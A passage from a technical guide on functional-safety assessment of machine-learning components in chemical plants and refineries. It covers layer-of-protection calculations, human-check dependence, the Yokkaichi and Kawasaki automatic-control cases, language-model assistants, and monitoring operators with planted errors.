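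The component predicted that the pressure would settle at 11 bar, so an operator who accepted its recommendation may take the alarm and a reading of 12 bar as signs of a brief overshoot. The operator may then wait for the pressure to fall, or for a new recommendation, until too little time is left to close the feed.

The guideline's table makes this worse because the assessor can count the same person twice. The operator's confirmation puts the component in class 2. If the assessor then treats the alarm, which also relies on the operator, as an independent system that limits the harm, the severity may fall from II to III. Together, the class and the lower severity change the table entry from an asterisk to AISL 0.2, although the plant has no protection that works without the operator.

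The council allows credit for an independent system only if the owner has confirmed its reliability by functional-safety methods. A proper assessment of an alarm would have to include the person who responds, and few ordinary alarms would pass. But someone who looks only at the diagram could easily miss the council's condition, so it is safer to give alarms no credit in the severity rating and to count them in the LOPA, where the operator's failure probability is explicit.

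### When two human checks fail together

The following LOPA uses illustrative figures. An optimisation component recommends a dangerously high feed rate twice a year. The operator who checks the recommendation misses the error one time in ten and fails to respond to the later pressure alarm one time in ten. The interlock and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. The owner tolerates at most one rupture in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ a year), which is a looser target than in the first drum example.

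If all the safeguards fail independently, the plant meets the target easily:

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

This is one rupture in 500,000 years, but the calculation assumes that an operator who has just accepted a wrong output is as likely as anyone else to respond correctly to the alarm.

THERP, the method behind the checking probabilities in the previous section, has formulas for such cases. The analyst first estimates N, the probability of failing at the second task if the two tasks had nothing to do with each other. The analyst then judges how closely they are connected, for example whether the same person does both, how much time passes between them and whether they rely on the same information. If the dependence is high, the probability of failing at the second task after failing at the first is:

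(1 + N) / 2

With N at 0.1, the probability that the operator fails to respond to the alarm rises to 0.55, and the plant narrowly misses its target:

2 × 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The first check may also be weaker than assumed in the LOPA. SPAR-H gave a failure probability of 0.5 for an operator with a misleading display. With that figure, the rupture frequency is 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year (one in about 18,000 years), more than five times the target.

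The table shows the result for each of THERP's five levels of dependence. The last two columns give ruptures per 100,000 years, so the target is 1.

| Dependence | Formula | Probability of failing to respond to the alarm | Ruptures if the check fails 1 time in 10 | Ruptures if the check fails 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
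| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 10 |

If the check is good, the plant passes with moderate dependence and fails with high dependence, and choosing between them takes judgement. The alarm gives the operator new information, which supports moderate dependence. However, the same person responds minutes later with the component's explanation still on the screen, which supports high dependence. When a judgement like this decides whether the plant passes, the owner should improve the design instead of arguing for the lower level of dependence.

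Many LOPA teams avoid the choice by counting each operator only once per scenario. In this example, that gives the same result as assuming complete dependence, two ruptures per 100,000 years.

### Which safeguard closes the gap

If the check fails half the time and the dependence is high, the owner has to reduce the frequency by a factor of at least 5.5.

| Change | Ruptures per 100,000 years | Meets the target? |
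|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | No |
| Halve the number of wrong recommendations | 2.8 | No |
| Improve the check so that it fails 1 time in 10 | 1.1 | No |
| Have another person answer the alarm, with low dependence | 1.5 | No |
| Make both human improvements | 0.29 | Yes |
| Add a separate cap that stops 9 in 10 wrong recommendations | 0.55 | Yes |
| Reduce the interlock's PFD to 0.0015 | 0.83 | Yes |

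Halving the wrong recommendations may achieve even less than the table suggests, because operators may check a better model less carefully. The two human improvements are sufficient only if made together. The owner would need evidence that the check fails only one time in ten, and a second person who has not seen the recommendation would have to be available on every shift.

The cap is attractive because it stops the mistake before the pressure rises. But it has to detect the wrong recommendations, and many of them may lie within the normal range. If it stops only eight in ten, the result is 1.1 and the plant misses the target again. The cap also needs its own logic, because if it runs in the control system alongside the alarm, IEC 61511 lets the owner count only one of them. Without credit for the alarm, the result is exactly 1, which leaves no margin.

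The interlock is the best choice here. It reacts to the pressure, so it doesn't have to recognise the mistake, and its performance doesn't depend on what the operator believes. To meet the target, its PFD must be no higher than about 0.0018:

0.00001 / (2 × 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0018

That requires a conventional SIL 2 function, since the guideline rules out an ML component at that level. One way to get there is to test the interlock more often. For a simple safeguard with hidden faults, the average PFD is roughly the yearly rate of dangerous faults multiplied by half the time between tests. A fault rate of 0.02 a year and a yearly test give the present 0.01:

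0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01

Testing every eight weeks would reduce this to about 0.0015. But each test is another opportunity to leave the interlock out of service, as happened at Buncefield. A second complete interlock, with its own sensor, logic and valve, may be the better solution. If the two share 10% of their faults, the pair has a PFD of about 0.0011, and the plant would have about 0.6 ruptures per 100,000 years:

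0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

Weak human checks also mean that the interlock has to act more often. In the original calculation, the pressure reaches its trip point 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. With the weaker check and high dependence, it reaches the trip point 0.55 times a year, or about once every 22 months. If the operators caught nothing, it would do so twice a year. The PFD ranges for SIL 1 to 4 don't apply at that rate, so the owner would have to assess the interlock by its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

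### Where international standards place the model

The component's classification depends partly on how it affects the number of times the interlock must act. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their influence on a safety function. The examples on the right apply its levels, as given in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, to the drum and the catalyst.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
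|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A model that closes the feed in place of the interlock |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model that looks for faults in the interlock's sensor |
| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the safety system, with or without automated decisions in the resulting function | A model that helps engineers choose the trip point |
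| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model that recommends feed rates |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Catalyst diagnosis with separate protection |

The experts' example for level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The optimisation component does this, so it fits level C even though it only gives advice. Level D requires enough separation and control of the component's behaviour to rule out any effect on the safety function.

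The experts also sort the technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to cover what those standards don't, and no sufficient methods were known for class III in 2024. The experts expect deep-learning models to fall more often into class II or III. At level D the class makes no difference, because conventional risk reduction is enough. At every other level, including C, the report had no recognised solution for class III.

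This is a strong reason for the owner of a complicated optimisation model to aim for level D. A fixed cap on the feed rate and a separate interlock bring the component closer to level D, but the component remains at level C if it at all affects how often the interlock has to act.

TR 5469 sets no requirements, so an owner cannot claim to comply with it as it can with IEC 61511. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes the same gap. Developers build AI so differently from conventional safety software that they need alternative arguments to show it is safe. The institution advises caution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large.

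ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, in three parts. DIN, the German standards body, describes part 1 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, as requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The drum's interlock would be such a function. ISO/IEC proposed part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record, *Artificial intelligence*.

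A committee draft can still change considerably, so an owner shouldn't base a safety case on it. The owner doesn't need the new specification for the interlock, because IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 already specify how to design, test and maintain it.

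## Reassessing when the model moves from advice to automatic control

An owner may install an ML component that only advises operators, find that its advice is good, and then let it control the plant directly. Even if the software stays the same, the old assessment no longer applies, because no one now reviews a wrong output before it affects the plant.

### An optimiser that only advises

In the operation optimisation example from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, the ML component calculates operating parameters in real time from data on the equipment, the weather and production. In this class 3 arrangement, the operator compares the calculated parameters with sensor readings and experience, and then chooses the values.

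The council also assumes two kinds of conventional protection. An external safety mechanism monitors the proposed parameters and checks whether the equipment is approaching a dangerous condition, while the usual alarms and emergency shutdown work separately. With these in place, the component receives no SIL, and its AISL is between 0 and 0.2, depending on the severity. The council warns that other optimisers may get a different result.

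This result depends on the operator more than the class alone suggests. During testing, a developer normally has to keep the rate of dangerous outputs as close to zero as possible. The council waives this requirement for an optimiser if the external mechanism and the operator's judgement keep excessive values out of the plant. An owner who removes the operator's judgement therefore has to reconsider a test criterion that the developer set when building the model.

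The example's safety target has a similar weakness. It requires the component to keep each parameter within the equipment's safe range. But strong heating may be safe only with full cooling, and a component could combine it with weak cooling while keeping both within their ranges. An experienced operator would probably refuse that combination, so the owner needs to add a rule against it before automatic control begins.

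### One column, three arrangements

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by heating it at the bottom. The substance with the lower boiling point evaporates, rises and leaves at the top, where a condenser cools it back into liquid. Suppose an ML component calculates positions for two valves, one for the steam that heats the column and one for the liquid that leaves at the bottom.

If the steam valve opens too far, or the condenser loses its cooling water, the pressure rises. This column can withstand the highest pressure the steam can cause, but the rush of vapour can bend the trays. The repair would cost 8 million yen and nobody would need medical attention, so the severity is III. An independent interlock shuts off the steam before the trays bend, but it fails one time in 100. The assessor counts the interlock in the LOPA and doesn't use it to lower the severity to IV.

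| Arrangement | What the operator does | Class | AISL | Internal quality level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Chooses both valve positions, using the output as one source of information | 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Confirmation | Accepts or rejects each pair of positions | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Closed loop | Watches the column and can switch the component off | 1 | * | Depends on the SIL assessment |

When the model only gives advice, the owner keeps the existing controls and interlock, and makes sure operators still see the readings they would use without the component. At internal quality level 1, the developer investigates and records the main causes of poor quality. Confirmation requires enough time for each check and a measurement that the model doesn't use. The developer must now also analyse, fairly completely, how a loss of quality would affect the whole system.

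In closed-loop control, the component moves the valves itself and reads the results from the sensors, so no safeguard may depend on a person noticing a bad setting before it takes effect. The owner needs the interlock, a limit on valve positions that is separate from the component, and a way to switch the component off.

A cap that qualifies as an external safety mechanism would lower the AISL to 0 for advice and to 0.1 for confirmation. The table lists no such reduction for the closed loop, where the owner needs the cap most, and shows only an asterisk there.

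### Three results of the SIL assessment

Suppose the condenser loses its cooling once every two years, the component calculates a dangerously high steam setting twice a year, and the owner tolerates bent trays at most once every 100 years (0.01 a year). The assessor first works out how often the interlock has to act.

| Arrangement | Dangerous settings that reach the column per year | Times the interlock must act per year | Bent trays per year |
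|---|---|---|---|
| Advice or confirmation, if the operator misses 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| Closed loop without a cap | 2 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| Closed loop with a cap that stops 9 in 10 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.007 |

Without a cap, the closed loop misses the target. The 0.025 figure is approximate because the interlock would act too often for the PFD method. With the cap, the result is the same as with an operator, and the component doesn't have to reduce risk. The assessment gives no SIL.

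No SIL combined with an asterisk gives AISL 0.2. If the component previously only advised, this is stricter than its old level of 0.1, and the developer has to meet internal quality level 2 instead of 1. If an operator previously confirmed its outputs, the requirement stays the same, as long as conventional equipment takes over the operator's work. In both cases, the owner has to design, test and maintain that equipment.

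The second possible result is SIL 1. Suppose the owner wants to do without the interlock and have the ML component shut off the steam when the cooling fails. Its PFD may then be at most 0.02:

0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02

That is in the SIL 1 range, so the component needs AISL 1, internal quality level 3 and conformity with IEC 61508. Even then, this design would miss the target. About 0.2 dangerous settings a year still get past the cap, 20 times the tolerable frequency. Without the interlock, nothing else would stop them, because the owner can't rely on the component to catch its own mistakes.

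The third result is SIL 2 or higher. If the owner tolerates bent trays only once in 500 years, the PFD for cooling failures falls to 0.004:

0.002 / 0.5 = 0.004

The council prohibits using an ML component for this, so the owner has to redesign the system and start again from step 1. Returning to operator confirmation would not be enough, because the interlock would still have to act 0.7 times a year and the trays would still bend 0.007 times a year. The owner could instead keep the conventional interlock and improve its PFD to about 0.0028, which would make it a SIL 2 function.

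### From advice to control at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa Electric and the chemical company JSR moved a machine-learning system from advice to automatic control on a real column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. In March 2021, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes listed the system among its practical cases as an advisory tool. The developers had trained the machine-learning component on a simulator and tested it on a year of plant data. It calculated energy-saving settings within the safe range, and the operator decided whether to use them.

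Ten months later, the component was moving the valves itself. Yokogawa (2022) reports that it controlled the column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. An owner who classified a closed-loop system by copying the council's case would therefore assign the wrong class, even though the case describes the same project.

The companies made the change in steps. They tested the model on past data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and on live data, where they checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. Then, for six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the valve positions they accepted into the control system, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The companies gave the model direct control only after those six months.

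JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The company formally adopted the system in March 2023, after nearly a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) announced this as the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said the system had been running for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

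A long trial with operators in the loop is a sensible precaution, but how much can it prove? Before the project, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes. At that pace, six months contain about 17,500 decisions. Suppose not one recommendation was dangerous. If dangerous outputs occur at random, a period of T years without any is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly rate of up to:

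3 / T

For a six-month trial, that is six dangerous outputs a year, three times as many as in the column example. For a four-year trial, it is 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. The owner still needs the cap and the interlock even after a trial with no dangerous outputs.

The trial also differs from automatic control because operators can interrupt a series of small errors. If each setting lets the liquid level drift slightly, an operator may correct it after an hour. In a closed loop, the component bases its next output on the drifted level, and the error may grow. An assessor should ask how long operators went without changing a recommendation, as well as how many they accepted in total.

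### Taking back control

Sakura said at the conference that the AI model at Yokkaichi was never the only safety barrier. Rule-based limits restrict what the component can do, and the earlier alarms and interlocks still work. Yokogawa also describes emergency shutdown equipment that works with the control system, and a planned response to AI malfunctions.

Operators can stop the component and return to the conventional control system. However, the plant had tried and failed to automate the two valves with that system, so operators were adjusting them by hand. If they switch the component off, they have to adjust the valves by hand again, and an operator who joined after 2022 may never have done it.

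The column may also be in an unfamiliar state at that moment. Employees told Yokogawa that the component moves both valves at once, which a person can't do, and sometimes in ways no operator would think of. The owner should therefore apply the response-time test to the whole takeover, until the column is stable again, and not only to pressing the stop button. The owner also has to decide where the valves go when the component stops. If they stay in their last positions, a dangerous steam setting remains until somebody changes it.

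In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an employee recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in unexpected ways. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually during the test, so the AI evidently stayed in control after each call.

Nothing went wrong, and letting the component continue may have been the right decision. But making that decision takes time, and written conditions for stopping the component would make it unnecessary.

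The operators have since become comfortable with the system, and one employee described its reliability as 100%. Such trust is understandable after years of good performance, but it is also how automation bias develops. An assessor should give little credit to supervision by someone who considers the component perfect. The plant-safety guideline gives it none, because a closed loop is class 1 even when a person supervises it.

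### Automatic control at Kawasaki

At the Kawasaki refinery, by contrast, ENEOS and Preferred Networks used an optimiser whose output was "directly reflected in plant operation", according to the council's 2021 summary, so it was never an adviser. The documented human role was already the one that the owner eventually used.

The 2021 assessment specifies two protections within the component. One keeps the component's outputs within the safe operating range, and the other displays the warning "this is an unknown field" when the plant enters conditions the training data did not cover. The developers also set a target for how often this warning may fail to appear. Outside the component, interlocks and safety valves protect the equipment, and operators still monitor the plant.

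If the component only displays the warning and keeps moving the valves, an operator has to take over in conditions that are probably unfamiliar to the operator too. A better design would automatically switch to settings that engineers have already shown to be safe, giving the operator time to investigate.

Automatic operation has since spread to a second unit. The AI system has run a butadiene extraction unit continuously since January 2023, according to the company announcement in Assembly Line's *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System*. It began running a crude oil distillation unit in January 2024, according to another announcement in Assembly Line's *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation of Crude Oil Processing Unit*. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as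 in regular operation.

The crude oil unit has 24 main operating factors and 930 sensors, compared with two valves at Yokkaichi. Twenty-four factors form 276 pairs, and in any pair, two values that are each within range could be unsafe together. The butadiene assessment can't cover these combinations, so the crude oil unit needs its own assessment.

### What the companies claim

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials say that the Yokkaichi system cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40%. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure is not a 40% cut in the plant's total energy use. ENEOS says its AI system at Kawasaki is more economical, stable and efficient than manual operation.

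All these results come from companies that sell or use the systems. Control Global produced its report with Yokogawa's support. For the 2023 announcement, the research firm IoT Analytics searched public sources to check whether the adoption was a world first, which has no bearing on whether it was safe. The manager who proposed the project at Yokogawa and his main contact at JSR had worked together on the committee for the plant-safety guideline, so they presumably knew the method well, but their project is not an independent test of it.

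The companies also claim a safety benefit because operators no longer make manual errors. This is plausible for a task that operators had to repeat every 15 minutes. To demonstrate it, the companies would have to publish how often alarms and interlocks activated before and after the change, preferably with an outside check of the records.

Yokogawa's published accounts also disagree on whether the control model changed, which an assessor would need to settle. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. In a later account, it says a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. The accounts could both be correct if the modifications did not require a new version and the developers improved the model for other reasons. But if the version changed, the 35-day test and the following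 years are not a continuous record of the same model.

### Assistants that write text

The components at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki calculate numbers for a fixed task. A large language model is an ML component that produces text. An owner could connect one to plant manuals and live data so that operators can ask it questions. An agent is a language model that can also take actions through other software. The years of operation at Yokkaichi are not evidence that such an agent would control a column safely.

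The council's guideline has no use case for language models, but its classes still apply if the assessor looks at what the system has permission to change.

| What the language model can do | Class |
|---|---|
| Explain in free text why the pressure might be rising | 3 |
| Fill in a set-point or work order that takes effect once a person approves it | 2 |
| Write a set-point to the control system | 1 |
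| Issue, postpone or cancel a work order by itself | 1 |

A set-point is the target value that a conventional controller is set to maintain. A model that writes set-points is acting directly on the process, even though the controller moves the valve, because the controller follows the target without checking whether it is sensible.

Work orders are easier to overlook. A technician may notice if an agent orders the replacement of a healthy valve. But if the agent cancels the inspection of a corroded pipe, nobody goes to the pipe or receives a document to question, so the mistake may stay hidden for months.

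Free text, like an anomaly score, is class 3 only if the operator has other grounds for the decision. If an operator asks the model which valve to close and closes it without checking anything else, the model's output determines the action, so the arrangement is class 2 at best.

Text is also harder to check automatically than a number. A conventional rule can reject a steam setting above 80%, but it can't easily screen a paragraph that recommends "a little more heat". The owner can require the agent to enter any proposed change in a form with the equipment number, value and unit, and have conventional logic check those fields. The explanation can remain in free text, as long as the control system acts only on the form.

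Testing is difficult because operators can ask the same question in many ways. Suppose 1% of the possible wordings produce a dangerous answer. A test with 20 randomly chosen wordings would find the problem only about 18% of the time:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

An owner can reduce the problem by limiting the assistant to a short list of tasks. The owner can then also specify the inputs, as the guideline requires, something no one can do for an assistant that accepts any question.

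Approval can fail as a safeguard if an agent proposes changes faster than an operator can check them. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to check each change and the agent proposes 60 an hour. An operator with no other work can check only 30. The software should hold the rest until the operator has checked them. It should also show the operator the whole plan, because a series of changes can be dangerous even if each one looks harmless. For example, raising the feed may be acceptable, and so may reducing the cooling, but not both in the same hour.

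### When one model feeds another

The council requires a separate assessment for each ML component in a system. It has no special procedure for a component whose output becomes another component's input.

Yet one of its own practical cases contains such a chain. In Yokogawa's wall-thickness system, one model estimates the current pipe wall thickness, and a second uses that estimate to predict the thickness 30 days ahead. Suppose the owner accepts errors of up to 0.5 mm on the dangerous side. If the first model overestimates the current thickness by 0.4 mm and the second underestimates the coming corrosion by 0.3 mm, each error is within the limit, but the final prediction is 0.7 mm too high.

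Testing the models separately can miss this, because if the developer tests the second model with measured thicknesses, that model never receives the first model's mistakes. The developer should test the whole chain, feeding the first model's outputs to the second.

The avoidability class can also be wrong. Suppose a maintenance engineer uses the thickness prediction as one source of information, which puts the thickness model in class 3. The owner then connects the model to an optimiser that raises the pressure when the pipes appear strong enough. The engineer still sees the prediction but doesn't control how the optimiser uses it. If the optimiser works in a closed loop, the thickness model is in effect class 1. A burst pipe might kill someone, so its severity may be higher than that of any mistake the assessor considered for the optimiser alone.

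Two components can also influence each other. The optimiser may raise the flow because the wall seems thick, and the higher flow may speed up corrosion. If the thickness model was not trained on data from such high flows, its estimate may become less accurate just as the pipe starts to thin faster. Each model may have passed its own test without being tested under the conditions that the two create together.

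Warnings can get lost between components too. An optimiser may report that it is outside its training range, but the next component may have no input for that message and treat the optimiser's output as reliable. A language model that summarises an early warning for the operator may leave out the location or present a guess as a diagnosis, in which case an operator who approves the summary has not confirmed the original warning.

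An assessor can handle much of this by following each output to the first point where a person checks it or it takes effect in the plant. Every component before that point should get the class that applies there. If an output takes several paths, the class should come from the path with the least human involvement. Adding a connection between two components then requires a new assessment of both, even if neither model has changed.

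## Keeping the assessment valid in operation and meeting legal duties

An avoidability judgement can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. When the drum's owner approved the early-warning component, the operator needed 24 of the 25 minutes available. That calculation assumed a certain night crew, a practised operator and a model trained on the plant as it was then. The component's success can undermine these assumptions, because an owner who has seen two years of good warnings has less reason to pay for patrols and a full crew.

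### What changes after start-up

Staff cuts are the easiest change to detect because they appear on the crew list before they take effect. If the night technician also has to cover a second unit, closing the drum's feed valve might take seven minutes instead of four, raising the total response time to 27 minutes. The owner should therefore repeat the time test before the new roster starts. If the response no longer fits within the time available, the assessor should treat the system as class 1 until the owner shortens the response or adds a safeguard that doesn't need a person.

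It tends to be harder to notice when patrols stop. A technician who walks past the drum twice a shift may read the local gauge or hear something odd, but the control room gets no alarm when the walks stop. One sign is that people no longer report any faults before the component does. The owner then has to restore the walks, install a separate sensor, or remove the patrol from the assessment and accept the stricter result.

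Model drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions in the plant no longer match the training data. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, notes that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. If a refinery switches to a more corrosive crude oil, for example, its pipes may thin faster than the wall-thickness model predicts. A growing gap between predicted and measured thickness is the sign of drift, especially if the predictions are usually too high. Maintenance engineers should then stop using the model to postpone inspections. They should also measure the pipes and have the developer retrain the model. The retrained model needs its own assessment.

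Equipment changes give the clearest warning that the assessment may need review, because somebody has to order the work. If the owner replaces the drum's gas valve with a faster one, the early-warning component will have been trained on the old valve's behaviour. The change-approval form should record whether any ML component uses data from the equipment, and whether an operator needs the equipment to respond to a wrong output. If either is true, the assessor should review the case before the unit restarts, without waiting for performance data.

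Operators can also lose the skill to run the plant by hand. This is the hardest change to notice, because a column under automatic control looks the same whether or not anyone in the control room could take over. Only a drill reveals the loss, and operators who have lost the skill then need practice.

### A monitoring scheme

The measures below would cover the drum. The triggers are illustrative, and an owner should set them from the plant's own assessment.

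| Measure | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per 100 outputs | Half or twice the rate at approval | Compare with the results of planted errors |
| Wrong outputs caught and missed | Any missed one that ends in an alarm or interlock trip | Find the cause and recalculate the LOPA |
| Time spent on each check | Half take under two minutes, or one in 20 finishes too late | Observe some checks and repeat the time test |
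| Planted errors | Three misses in the last ten | Stop counting the operator as a safeguard |
| Manual-control drills | A team takes longer than the time available | Retrain the team and repeat the drill |

Check times are useful because the assessor assumed that diagnosis takes eight minutes. If the median is 40 seconds, operators aren't doing the check the assessor approved. A long time is much weaker evidence that they did it, since an operator can leave a window open while doing something else. The software should therefore prompt the operator to enter the local gauge reading, which they have to get from outside the model.

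Missed outputs are harder to count because the owner needs another way to learn the right answer. For wall thickness, each ultrasonic measurement gives that answer. For pipe images, the owner can inspect a random sample of the pipes that the component passed, but even a clean sample can miss a serious problem. If the component labels 2,000 pipes "inspection not required" and inspectors find nothing wrong with a random 60, up to 5% of the 2,000, or about 100 pipes, could still need attention at 95% confidence.

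Three misses in a set of ten planted errors, also called seeded errors, trigger an investigation. This threshold balances the risk of investigating a good crew against the risk of overlooking a bad one. Operators who miss 10% of errors on average would reach it only about 7% of the time, while those who miss 40% would reach it about 83% of the time. The owner will occasionally investigate a good crew, but that does far less harm than relying on a bad one for a year.

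The owner also has to decide in advance what happens when the operator stops counting. With the interlock at its original maximum PFD, the drum would then rupture ten times as often as the company tolerates:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005 per year

A better interlock may take months to design and install. Until then, the plant needs a temporary measure, such as having a second person read the local gauge at fixed times, or shutting down the unit if nobody is available. Without a written plan, the most likely response to a bad test result is to schedule some training and keep operating as before.

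### Why a low override rate proves little

Managers may take a falling override rate as evidence that the model has improved. It might have. But operators also override less when they stop looking, and the rate alone can't distinguish the two. Here are two invented plants with 1,000 outputs a year and no unnecessary overrides:

| | Good model, attentive operators | Poor model, inattentive operators |
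|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 90 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 1 | 81 |
| Expected catches among 20 planted errors | 18 | 2 |

Both plants report 0.9 overrides per 100 outputs, although one lets through 81 times as many wrong outputs. Only the planted errors separate them.

The same test also gives a rough estimate of the real mistakes:

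wrong outputs ≈ justified overrides / catch rate

With nine justified overrides and a 90% catch rate, the estimated number of wrong outputs is ten, one of them missed. With the cautious catch rate of 72%, which is still consistent with a result of 18 out of 20, the estimate rises to 12.5 wrong outputs, with 3.5 missed. The formula assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to catch. If the planted errors are more obvious, as is likely when someone invents them at a desk, the owner will underestimate the misses.

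A high override rate needs the same treatment. It can mean that the model has drifted or that operators are rejecting good outputs. Once the right answers are known, an engineer should review a sample of overrides and record how many were justified.

### How many planted errors are enough

Thirty caught out of 30 sounds like proof that operators can catch wrong outputs. For a true miss rate p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

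p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Catching all 30 wrong outputs supports a claimed miss rate no lower than about 10%, the usual LOPA figure for an operator. One miss in the 30 raises that limit to about 15%. To support a miss rate of 5%, operators would have to catch 59 wrong outputs in a row.

The 10% bound applies only to the mix of teams and errors that the owner tested. If five shift teams faced six errors each, a team that caught all six could still have a miss rate as high as 39%. If the component wrongly reported "normal" in only ten of the 30 tests, the bound for those errors is 26%, and they are the ones most likely to hurt someone. An owner who can run only 30 tests a year should therefore use most of them on false "normal" reports, since operators will see plenty of false warnings anyway.

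Another weakness of spreading thirty tests over a year is that the January results are weak evidence of how operators perform in December. The yearly total is useful for setting the operator's failure probability, while the last ten results give an earlier warning of decline. The count should restart after a major model update, because operators may trust the new version more or less than the old one.

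Passing this test doesn't establish that the operator counts as a protection layer in the LOPA, because the test measures only whether operators notice a wrong output. They also have to respond in time, which the drills test.

### Evidence on skill loss

The multinational guidance warns that overreliance on AI can cause operators to lose the skills they need to run equipment safely by hand. It does not measure the effect, and the only remedy it lists alongside that risk is to educate staff about AI. Measurements of this skill loss come mostly from medicine and aviation.

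Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

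This is a fall of about a fifth within months among experienced doctors. If a pipe inspector's detection rate fell in the same proportion, from 90% to 71%, the inspector would miss almost three times as many corroded pipes. But the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The researchers also didn't test whether the skill came back with practice.

The result probably applies best to people who review pipe photographs, since they also search images for small defects. It is weaker evidence about the column at Yokkaichi, where an operator who takes over has to use two valves to steady the process.

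An older aviation study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), comes closer to that task. Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

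Pilots already had thousands of hours of flying experience, but newer operators at an automated column need initial training before the owner worries about skill decay.

The aviation result also suggests that having operators move the valves when the plant is calm tests the skill that lasts longest. A better drill starts with the component switched off while the column is in a difficult state and one instrument is reading wrongly, preferably in a simulator. The owner should record how long each team takes to find the fault and to steady the column. A team that took 20 minutes last year and takes 35 now has lost skill, even if it succeeds both times.

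### What the record contains and who signs it

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes offers a template for recording each step of the assessment. FDMA notes that the second edition added explanatory comments to the template. People outside the company also read the record, because plant owners have to explain their safety measures to regulators and local communities.

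For the operation phase, the guideline has four steps: confirm the quality in use, then the external quality, then the internal quality, and update the system. Starting with quality in use is sensible, because an overlooked pipe matters even when every accuracy figure for the model looks good. But the guideline leaves out staff procedures, so the owner has to add the evidence about people. One workable division of responsibility is:

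| Entry in the record | Who signs |
|---|---|
| The output's path, its avoidability class and its dangerous errors | Owner's process-safety engineer |
| The severity of each error, with the people and equipment at risk | Owner's process-safety engineer and maintenance manager |
| Crew size, response times, separate measurements and authority to stop | Operations manager, after operators have tried the response |
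| Model version, training data, known limits and test results | Vendor |
| Independent safeguards and their test results | Owner's functional-safety engineer |
| Monitoring results, triggers and temporary measures | Operations manager |
| Acceptance of the remaining risk | Site manager |

The vendor signs off on the model's performance but not on the harm its errors could cause, because that harm depends on the plant. A vendor may know that its model overestimates wall thickness by more than 0.5 mm in 2% of cases. On a cooling-water pipe, such an error might cause a puddle. On a pipe carrying hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, the same error might kill the people working below. The owner knows what is in the pipe, who works near it and which valves can isolate it.

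Under the guideline, the owner converts its requirements into levels and gives these to the vendor. This saves both sides a lot of explaining, but a vendor given only "AISL 0.2" won't know that the level depends on an operator reading a separate gauge. If the vendor later redesigns the screen so that reading the gauge is optional, it may unknowingly invalidate the assessment. The contract should state the assumptions behind the level and require the vendor to announce every update in advance.

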